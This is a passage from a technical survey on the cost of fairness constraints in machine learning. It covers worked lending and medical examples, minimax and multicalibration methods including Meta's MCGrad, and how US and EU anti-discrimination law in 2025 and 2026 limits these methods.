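The blood marker that has opposite meanings in group A and in 60% of group B is a balanced input. A's best rule is right for everyone in A but wrong for 60% of B, while B's best rule is right for everyone in B but wrong for everyone in A. Liang and colleagues give an example of skewed inputs that fits a medical test. Half of each group has the disease, and the test is always right for A but wrong for 40% of B. Following the test is best for both groups, yet A has the lower error. If the model isn't given a patient's group,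 it can equalise the errors only by ignoring the test and guessing.

| Input | Errors at the highest total accuracy | Equal errors | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood marker (balanced) | A 0%, B 60% | 37.5% | 10.7% |
| Test (skewed), group unknown | A 0%, B 40% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Test (skewed), group known | A 0%, B 40% | 40% | 25% |

In the last row, the model follows the test in B and is designed to make mistakes in A. Liang and colleagues proved that if the inputs reveal the group, the worse-served group has its lowest achievable error at every point on the frontier. Equalizing the errors therefore neither harms nor helps B.

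Inputs tend to be skewed when they are more informative about one group, for instance because richer patients have more accurate medical records. They can be balanced when the same fact means different things for each group. Frequent changes of address may be a good sign for high-income borrowers, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign for low-income borrowers, who move because of evictions. An analyst can check whether inputs are skewed or balanced by training two shared models, each chosen to minimize one group's error, and comparing both groups' errors under each model. If the inputs are skewed, adding inputs that make them balanced would remove any reason to raise both groups' errors.

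### The objection to levelling down

If a hospital ignores a useful test, patients in group B get worse diagnoses, and they gain nothing from patients in group A getting worse diagnoses too. Economists express this objection through the Pareto principle, which forbids choosing an outcome that is worse for some people and better for nobody. Hu and Chen proved that a designer who always prefers the model with the stricter fairness rule will sometimes violate this principle.

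Their classifier draws a line through the data and gives everyone on one side a positive decision. The fairness rule limits how closely people's distance from the line may be related to their group. As the limit tightens, the line moves gradually and the classifier's training loss grows, but a person's decision changes only when the line passes them. That person may lose a positive decision without anyone else gaining one. Several such changes can leave both groups with fewer positive decisions and the designer with a worse classifier. On the Adult census data, tightening the rule sometimes raised a group's share of positive decisions and sometimes lowered it.

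The theorem doesn't show that large losses are common. The rule is also part of the problem, because the relation between group and distance is only a stand-in for the gap in decisions.

Some people accept levelling down because they think equality matters in itself. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects preferred more equal payments that left everyone with less. This shows that the view is fairly common, but not that it is right. Another reason to accept levelling down is that a gap between groups can do harm that the measured utilities leave out. If both groups buy houses in the same town, extra loans to A may raise prices for B, so lending less to A could help B even if B gets no more loans.

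A fairness rule may also be meant to correct a past wrong. Jabbari and Wang defend their limit on the gap between groups' average credit scores as a form of restorative justice that makes a lender invest in the group with lower scores. This argument supports improving results for group B, but it doesn't justify a hospital misdiagnosing patients in group A.

### When a rule helps the disadvantaged group

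A fairness rule is less likely to leave both groups worse off if the lender can set a separate threshold for each. *Protecting the Protected Group* analyses rules that, like demographic parity, equalise the groups' average utility from loans. Without a rule, the lender chooses the most profitable level of average utility for each group, and moving away from that level in either direction reduces its profit from the group. The most profitable common level therefore lies between the two original levels. The disadvantaged group gains or stays the same, and everyone in it who would have received a loan without the rule still gets one.

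This guarantee can fail if the rule equalises something other than what people want. In the paper's example, scaled here to 300 applicants per group, a default costs the lender twice what a repaid loan earns. Group A has 200 people with a 75% chance of repaying and 100 with a 25% chance. Group B has 100 people who are certain to repay and 200 who are certain to default. The lender approves 200 people in A and 100 in B, so B is worse off if everyone wants a loan.

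Among people who would repay, the lender approves 86% in group A and 100% in group B. The cheapest way to satisfy equal opportunity is to refuse 14 good borrowers in B. The price of fairness is 9.5%. A keeps all its loans, while B, the disadvantaged group, gets even fewer than before.

The paper proves that this can't happen if the same group is worse off without the rule, whether measured by the utility the rule equalises or by people's real utility. A regulator can therefore get the utilities wrong and still help the right group. For example, if its estimates are within a factor of 1.2 of everyone's real utility, it will correctly identify the worse-off group whenever one group's estimated average is more than 1.44 times the other's.

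### Loans that do harm later

These results treat every loan as a benefit, but a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one who was refused. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied a model in which a repaid loan raises a person's credit score, a default lowers it and a refusal leaves it unchanged. They assumed that any loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's score on average. Under this assumption, a lender that maximises profit never lowers a group's mean score, but one that follows demographic parity or equal opportunity may raise it, leave it unchanged or lower it.

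All three outcomes occur in the earlier example with 1,000 applicants per group if a repaid loan adds 10 points and a default subtracts 15. On average, a loan to someone in B then adds 7.5 points if they have a 90% chance of repaying and subtracts 5 if they have a 40% chance.

| Rule | Loans to B | Change in B's mean score | Price to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | +1.5 | 0% |
| Demographic parity | 500 | 0 | 11% |
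| Equal opportunity | 875 | −1.9 | 24% |

Group A's mean score rises by 3.75 points in every row, so both fairness rules widen the gap in scores while costing the lender money.

Liu and colleagues proved that if lending to a disadvantaged group at the majority's rate would lower the group's mean score, then demographic parity also lowers it when the group is small enough. The lender earns most of its profit from the majority, so it keeps the common rate close to the one it would choose for the majority alone. Equal opportunity does more harm than demographic parity in the example above, but it can do less in other cases. Tests on credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory.

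Fairness rules are more likely to help if the lender underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. If the people in B with an estimated 40% chance of repaying really had a 70% chance, each loan to them would raise the borrower's score by 2.5 points on average. Demographic parity would then raise B's mean score by 2.25 points instead of leaving it unchanged.

### When a fairer rule earns more later

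If loans raise people's scores, a fairer rule can also become cheaper for the lender. Suppose the lender in the earlier example approves an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying, so the loan breaks even on average. If the applicant repays and their chance rises to 60%, their next loan earns the lender 0.2 units on average. If they default, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. Approval therefore adds 0.1 units to the lender's expected profit in the next round, while refusal adds nothing.

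Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, turned this argument into a theorem. They compared rules that give different weights to fairness, judging each by the population it produces. The theorem applies if approving people at the break-even point makes them better customers, and if fairness means lowering the rejection rate of the group rejected most often. Then for any rule that gives fairness little or no weight, some fairer rule is at least as good for both the lender and the worst-off group, and better for one of them.

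If fairness instead means narrowing the gap in rejection rates, the lender may refuse more people in the better-off group, and its later gain from the disadvantaged group must outweigh its loss from the better-off one. In tests on credit scores of white and Black Americans, rules that gave fairness only a small weight were again worse than some fairer rule.

Valdrighi and colleagues count only the later round, so a lender still has to subtract what it loses at first by using the fairer rule. Their result is also misleading if utility means accuracy. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, which falls to 30% after a default, rises to 60% after a repayment and stays at 50% after a refusal. The lender can then correctly predict whether that person will repay 70% of the time after a default, 60% after a repayment and 50% after a refusal. Approval improves later accuracy by 15 percentage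 points on average, but two thirds of this improvement comes from people who have become worse borrowers.

### The price in a single round

Jabbari and Wang compare the price of fairness in one round of lending with the price over many rounds. Their model of scores is like Liu and colleagues' and divides applicants into three kinds. Lending to the first kind is profitable and raises their scores on average. Lending to the second loses money for now but raises their scores, so the model treats them as candidates for investment. Lending to the third loses money and lowers their scores. The fairness rule limits the gap between the groups' mean scores after the lender's decisions.

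An example based on their proof shows why the price can be so high in one round. Everyone in A has a score of 600 and is certain to repay. Everyone in B has a score of 599 and a 50% chance of repaying. A repaid loan earns the lender one unit and raises the borrower's score by ten points, while a default loses the lender one unit and lowers the score by ten points. Lending to B therefore changes neither the lender's expected profit nor B's expected mean score. Lending to everyone in A earns the most but widens the gap between the groups' mean scores from one point to 11. If the maximum allowed gap is two points, the lender can approve only a tenth of A, and the price is 90%. If it is one point, the lender can approve no one in A, and the price is 100%.

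The chances of repayment in this example differ widely even though the scores are close. Jabbari and Wang make the groups nearly identical by giving most people in both the same low score, at which hardly anyone repays. They also forbid loans to these people. Such loans could otherwise narrow the gap by lowering A's mean. If 99% of each group has the low score, the groups differ in only 1% of their members, and the price can still approach 100%.

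In this example, the price of fairness is high only if the rule is extremely strict. Lending to the top 1% of A raises A's mean by only 0.1 points, so the price is 90% if the maximum gap is 0.02 points and zero if it is 0.11. Jabbari and Wang give conditions under which the one-round price is lower, but the limit they prove is always above 87.5%.

### The price over many rounds

Over many rounds, Jabbari and Wang's lender can follow an investment policy of lending to everyone whose score should rise on average, even if it loses money on some of them at first. Scores have an upper limit, and most of these people eventually reach it. The lender then earns as much as it can from them in every round, so its early losses become a shrinking share of total profit.

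The proof implies roughly how many rounds of lending it takes to limit the price of fairness. Suppose everyone who gets loans reaches the top score within ten rounds, a repaid loan earns one unit, a default costs one unit, and people with the top score always repay. The price is then at most 30% over 100 rounds and 3% over 1,000. Over 30 rounds or fewer, the proof gives no useful limit. Few people borrow often enough for a lender to rely on this limit.

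The proof also assumes that the most profitable policy brings the same people to the top score. Under that assumption, a patient lender would invest in them even without a fairness rule, which is a major reason the long-run price of fairness is low.

Jabbari and Wang prove two versions of the result. In the first, scores change after every loan, and the lender continues only with people who have repaid so far. With a probability of at least 99%, the gap between the groups shrinks, and the price approaches a small value proportional to the risk of default. This version needs four main assumptions:

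- The lender never approves people who would lose it money and lose points themselves.
- Among the people it may approve, group A has an advantage that adds more than β points to its mean score.
- Each of these people has a risk of default no higher than β divided by a large multiple of the top score.
- Each repaid loan cuts the risk of default to a third or less, and people with the top score never default.

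The limit on default risk is the most restrictive of these. If the top score is 100, β is 10 and the large multiple is only 10, no borrower may have more than a 1% risk of default. Such a loan loses money on average only if a default costs more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns. The theorem therefore covers hardly any real investment in risky borrowers. It also excludes the example with the 90% price, where everyone in B had a 50% risk of default. A stricter fairness rule lowers the permitted risk further, because β cannot exceed the maximum gap and a smaller β means a lower risk limit.

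In the second version, the lender makes many loans to each person before it updates their score, which averages out bad luck. The price of fairness then falls to zero, and the limits on default risk are not needed. But the expected change in everyone's score must be a positive whole number. If a repaid loan adds two points and a default subtracts two, only people with a 75% or 100% chance of repaying meet this condition. Over 100 rounds, each person would also need about 92 loans between updates.

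The experiments suggest that the investment policy can work under weaker conditions. Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people for 100 rounds, with mean scores of 90 and 70 in the two groups. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than the three alternatives, one of which maximised profit in each round. The chance of success rose linearly with the score, so someone with a score of 70 had roughly a 30% risk of default. That is far more than the first version of the theorem allows.

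However, this long-run test used only synthetic data. Jabbari and Wang used real credit scores, of white and Black Americans, only in a single-round test, where the price of fairness fell to zero at a looser maximum gap than with synthetic data. The settings they list for their basic synthetic case also conflict with their assumption that profitable loans raise scores. The lender gains or loses two units per loan, while a repaid loan adds two points to the score and a default subtracts 14. Loans would then be profitable when the chance of repayment is above 50%, but would raise scores on average only when it is above 87.5%. The listed settings may contain a misprint.

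Both versions of the theorem also require the lender to approve about the same share of each group, a condition that Jabbari and Wang don't list. Their proof calculates the final gap from the scores of people who never get loans, and leaves out any difference between the groups in how many people reach the top score. Suppose 90% of A and 60% of B start with a score of 80 and eventually reach 100, while everyone else stays at 20. The mean scores rise from 74 to 92 in A and from 56 to 68 in B, so the gap widens from 18 points to 24. To narrow it, the lender would have to hold back good borrowers in A or lend to people in B who would probably default, and the theorem sets no limit on what either would cost.

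## Choosing a rule and a method that cost less

A deployer that loses too much by equalizing rates across groups can choose a fairness rule that doesn't require equality, improve the model for the groups it serves badly, or allow a small gap in rates. The law limits which of these options it may use.

### A floor instead of equality

Minimax group fairness minimises the error rate of the worst-served group instead of the gap in error rates between groups. It is max-min fairness applied to raw accuracy. The table compares it with equal errors in two earlier medical examples, the test that is less reliable for group B and the blood marker that has the opposite meaning for most of B. In both examples, the model doesn't know a patient's group.

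| Input | Errors at the highest total accuracy | Errors under minimax | Price of minimax | Price of equal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | A 0%, B 40% | A 0%, B 40% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Blood marker | A 0%, B 60% | 37.5% in both | 10.7% | 10.7% |

With the test, minimax avoids a loss that helps neither group, but it leaves a gap of 40 percentage points between them. With the blood marker, minimax doesn't lower the price of fairness, because B's errors can fall only if A's rise. A hospital that finds a price of 10.7% too high can set a looser limit. For example, if each group's error may be as high as 50%, the price is 4.8%.

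*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to repeated rounds of ordinary training. After each round, the software gives more weight to the group with the highest error. With the blood marker, training produces a model that suits A until B has 62.5% of the weight. Beyond that point it produces one that suits B, A's error becomes the higher one, and the weight moves back towards A. The final classifier picks one of the trained models at random for each patient. About 62.5% of them suit A, so both groups end up with an error of 37.5%. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) also searches for the right weights on the groups' errors, and considers only models that can't be improved for one group without harming another.

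The algorithms of Diana and colleagues also work for false positive or false negative rates. They allow looser limits too, so a designer can see how the total error changes with the limit. On some datasets, the researchers found minimax fairness strongly preferable to equalising outcomes.

Minimax can still greatly reduce total accuracy when one group is hard to predict. In the earlier example of a company choosing between two models, raising the worse-served group's accuracy from 54% to 55% reduced total accuracy by 26%, whereas a floor of 54% would not have reduced it at all.

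### Near-best accuracy in every group

A floor can instead depend on how well a model could serve each group. In multi-group learning, the designer lists the groups and a set of candidate rules, and wants one predictor whose error in every group is at most slightly higher than that of the group's best candidate. If the groups don't overlap, the predictor can use each group's best rule. But if the groups include women and people over 60, a woman over 60 belongs to both, and their best rules may disagree about her.

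Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, studied when one predictor can satisfy all the groups. This is always possible if each group's error is the average of its members' errors, because the best decision about a person then doesn't depend on which group we count them in. For example, accepting everyone with more than a 50% chance of a positive label minimises the error rate in every group.

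This fails for some other measures, such as the average of the false positive and false negative rates. Suppose someone with a 30% chance of a positive label belongs to one group with a base rate of 20% and another with a base rate of 50%. Accepting them improves this measure in the first group and worsens it in the second.

*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) describes a method that builds a list of rules. It starts with the rule that works best overall. If another rule does clearly better for some group, the method adds that rule to the top of the list, to be used only for that group, and then looks for another improvement.

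Suppose a population has equal numbers of older women, younger women, older men and younger men, and there are three candidate rules.

| Rule | Older women | Younger women | Older men | Younger men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Y | 80% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Z | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

X is the best single rule, with an accuracy of 75%. Using Y for women raises overall accuracy to 82.5%. Putting Z at the top of the list for older people raises it to 90%. Accuracy for women also rises to 90%, compared with 85% under their best single rule. In other cases, a new line can harm an overlapping group, and the method then has to add another line to correct this. The process must end eventually because every new line reduces the total error by at least a minimum amount.

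The approach loses little accuracy when the whole population is one of the listed groups, because the predictor must then also nearly match the best single rule for everyone. If that rule is 80% accurate and the allowed shortfall is one percentage point, the price of fairness relative to that rule is at most 1.25%.

#### The cost in data

The number of groups has surprisingly little effect on the amount of data needed. Tosh and Hsu proved that a more complicated, randomised predictor can have an excess error in each group of order

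√(log(number of rules × number of groups) / examples from the group).

The formula for training on one known group is the same, but without the number of groups. Ignoring constant factors, protecting 1,000 groups instead of one therefore takes about 50% more examples from each group when there are a million rules.

Halving the excess error takes four times as much data with this method. With the simple list, the proven bound requires eight times as much, and the bound also gets worse when the smallest group is a tiny share of the data. Tosh and Hsu calculate that Rothblum and Yona's original method needed 256 times as much. If each group has a candidate rule that is perfect for it, a relatively simple method needs only twice as much.

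The guarantee covers only groups that can be recognised from the model's inputs, so the method can't help the hospital whose inputs don't identify the patients for whom the blood marker has the opposite meaning. The guarantee also depends on the lists of groups and rules. Rothblum and Yona warn that someone who wants to discriminate could delete the features that identify a group, or offer only candidate rules that are bad for it.

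### Scores that are right in every group

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies a similar idea to scores. Scores are calibrated if they match the rate of positive labels, so that 40% of the people with a score of 0.4, for example, have a positive label. They are multicalibrated if this also holds within each listed group.

The lender in the earlier example had 1,000 applicants in each group and refused 800 people in group B who had an estimated 40% chance of repaying. Suppose rent records show that 400 of them have a 70% chance and the other 400 a 10% chance. The old score was calibrated for the 800 as a whole, but it was too low for the first half and too high for the second. Correcting it lets the lender approve 400 more people in B and raises its profit from 560 to 720 units.

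A standard way to correct scores is to find a group and a score level where the average outcome differs from the score, move those scores to the average outcome, and repeat. Moving the scores of the first 400 people from 0.4 to 0.7 reduces their average squared error by 0.3², or 0.09. With enough data, each correction therefore makes the model more accurate. Multicalibration does not inherently conflict with accuracy, since the true probabilities are calibrated for every group.

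But multicalibration doesn't equalise approval rates. The lender now approves 60% of B and 50% of A. Demographic parity would cost 5.6% of its profit, and the cheapest way to reach it would be to refuse 100 good prospects in B.

Multicalibration needs more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) established that limiting the calibration error to ε takes about 1/ε³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration takes about 1/ε², because a model that gives everyone the average outcome is calibrated, and that average is the only number to estimate. A multicalibrated model may need about 1/ε different score levels, each with enough data to estimate its own average. At ε = 0.05, the formulas give 8,000 examples for multicalibration and 400 for ordinary calibration. The best rate that follows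 from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original analysis of multicalibration is 1/ε⁷, which gives more than a billion examples at the same ε.

With a small, fixed number of groups, 1/ε² examples are enough, up to a constant factor. For instance, three overlapping groups divide people into at most eight cells, and the learner can estimate an average for each cell. This approach becomes impractical as the number of groups grows, since 20 groups can create about a million cells.

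Small groups get much weaker protection than these figures suggest, because the error measure weights each group by its share of the population. If a group is 1% of the population and its scores are wrong by five percentage points on average, it contributes only 0.0005 to the error. A limit of 0.05 would therefore permit any scores for this group. By the formula, a limit of 0.0005 would require eight billion examples. The formula describes the worst case, and many real problems will need fewer examples, but an analyst should still check the calibration of small groups separately.

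*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the theory to models that predict several linked quantities, such as a mean and a variance. With k quantities, its bound is proportional to

1/ε^(k+2) + log(number of groups)/ε².

The number of groups affects only the second term, but each further quantity multiplies the first by 1/ε.

#### Multicalibration at Meta

In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe the largest use of multicalibration they know of, in hundreds of models at Meta. The user lists features to protect, such as age and country, instead of defining every group. The software trains decision trees on these features and the model's scores, uses them to correct the scores, and repeats with the corrected scores as inputs. It stops when another round would raise the error on held-out data.

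On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error across many groups by 56% on average, compared with 1.4% for Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method. With 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, while the older method took about 5,000. MCGrad also improved accuracy measures, but it started from a logistic regression, so part of that gain may come from adding decision trees rather than from multicalibration.

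Meta's live tests are better evidence, because the models there already used decision trees and a simpler form of calibration. The version with MCGrad did significantly better for 24 of 27 models. In a separate evaluation of 120 production models, MCGrad reduced log loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, for 88.7% of them. However, the worst tenth of models had a drop of at least 2% in a measure of how well they find positives. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data. These production figures are overall measures, so they don't show how much any particular group gained.

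### Separate models that each group prefers

Zafar and colleagues (2017) and Ustun and colleagues (2019) proposed another test, which Hossain and colleagues describe. Each group may have its own classifier, but the group's members must do at least as well on average with that classifier as they would with any other group's.

Suppose utility is accuracy and each group gets the classifier that is most accurate for it, all chosen from the same family. No group could then get better accuracy from another group's classifier, so these classifiers pass this test, and the price of fairness relative to the best set of separate classifiers is zero. A shared model also passes, because all groups use the same classifier.

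Hossain and colleagues object that a deployer can pass the test while discriminating. Suppose everyone in groups A and B wants a loan and deserves one equally. A's classifier refuses everyone. B's classifier approves members of B but is built to recognise members of A from their other features and refuse them. Nobody in A would gain by switching to B's classifier, so the test finds no envy, even though members of B get all the loans.

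Their own test, group envy-freeness, compares the outcomes the two groups receive, so this trick fails. It is also easier to audit, because an outsider needs only the decisions, whereas the preference test requires access to both classifiers, which companies often keep private. But for loans that everyone wants, this stricter test amounts to demographic parity and has the same price of fairness. The preference test is therefore most useful when the deployer is trusted or the auditor can inspect the models.

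### Allowing a small gap

A rule that tolerates a limited gap between groups can avoid much of the price of fairness. In the lending example, letting approval rates differ by up to ten percentage points lowers the price of demographic parity from 11% to 7%.

The saving is larger if people's scores are spread evenly around the break-even point, because the loss then grows with the square of the reduction in the gap. Closing half of a 20-point gap causes only a quarter of the loss from closing all of it, and closing 16 of the 20 points causes 64% of that loss.

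When few people are accepted, it matters whether a tolerance limits the difference between groups' acceptance rates or their ratio. Rates of 50% and 45% differ by five points, as do rates of 6% and 1%, but in the second case one group's rate is six times the other's. A limit on the ratio would account for this. A tolerance should also be wide enough to test, since nobody can verify a two-point limit with a small sample.

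A tolerance can also be set relative to each group's best result. Krishnaswamy and colleagues let a group's errors exceed the lowest number achievable for that group by a fixed amount or a fixed factor. With a factor of 1.2, groups whose best error rates are 5% and 20% could have error rates of at most 6% and 24%.

### What American law permits

American law treats using group membership to make a decision differently from using it to test or train a model, so the method that reduces performance least may not be legally available.

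| Method | Needs group data in training | Needs group data when deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax error with a shared model | Yes | No |
| Multi-group learning or multicalibration for racial groups | Yes | Usually |
| The same methods for groups defined by ordinary features, such as a short credit history | No | No |
| Separate classifiers or thresholds | Yes | Yes |

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from basing decisions on race, sex and other protected attributes. Fallah and colleagues note that people commonly read it as ruling out different models for different groups. In hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages group-specific models, and a 1991 amendment explicitly forbids employment-test cut-off scores that differ by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lenders and employers therefore can't assume they may set different thresholds for different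 groups, which is what keeps the price of equal-rate rules low.

#### Less discriminatory alternatives

A shared model can also break the law through its effects. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group may be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. An employer or lender can defend the practice as a business necessity, but may still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need.

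This test doesn't normally require a firm to accept the full price of fairness. Suppose the lender uses the simple scorecard that earns 520 units and approves 150 people in B. A better shared rule earns 560 units and approves 200, so it is a strong candidate for a less discriminatory alternative. Demographic parity would earn 500 units and need a separate threshold for B, so it is a much weaker candidate.

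#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Job applicants can still sue under Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include such liability.

The change in credit goes further. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule in April 2026, which took effect on July 21, 2026, according to its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* says the rule removes the "effects test" from the agency's regulation and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the agency had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years since the Act, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the rule.

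The same rule restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders have used to reach underserved borrowers. Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. In August 2026, seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programmes, as Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

The courts may still overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a lawsuit against it on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* by Rouzer (2026), who writes for an organisation that represents the plaintiffs. It is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

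Lenders also can't ignore disparate impact altogether, because other laws still cover it. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

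A lender can face opposing pressure from federal and state governments. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026) announced in November that several states had written to Wells Fargo to oppose a federal investigation of its programmes for homebuyers of colour. For now, the methods with the least legal risk improve a shared model with ordinary features, such as rent records, and use protected attributes only to test the result.

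### What European law permits

European Union law also distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination is a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A fairer model that works equally well is evidence that the current one isn't necessary. The EU's directives cover race and sex in access to services, and a longer list of characteristics, including age and disability, in employment.

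Using a separate rule for each group may count as direct discrimination. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics supported the difference. From November 2026, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 bars lenders from using especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to assess whether a consumer can repay.

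Testing for bias requires some of the same data. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing sensitive data unless a specific exception applies. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, created one for providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment models. These providers may process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, such as synthetic data, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete it afterwards. The exception helps a provider measure the gap between ethnic groups or train a fairer shared model, but it doesn't authorise a lender to set a different threshold for each group. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems and widening the exception, so providers should check the current dates and conditions.
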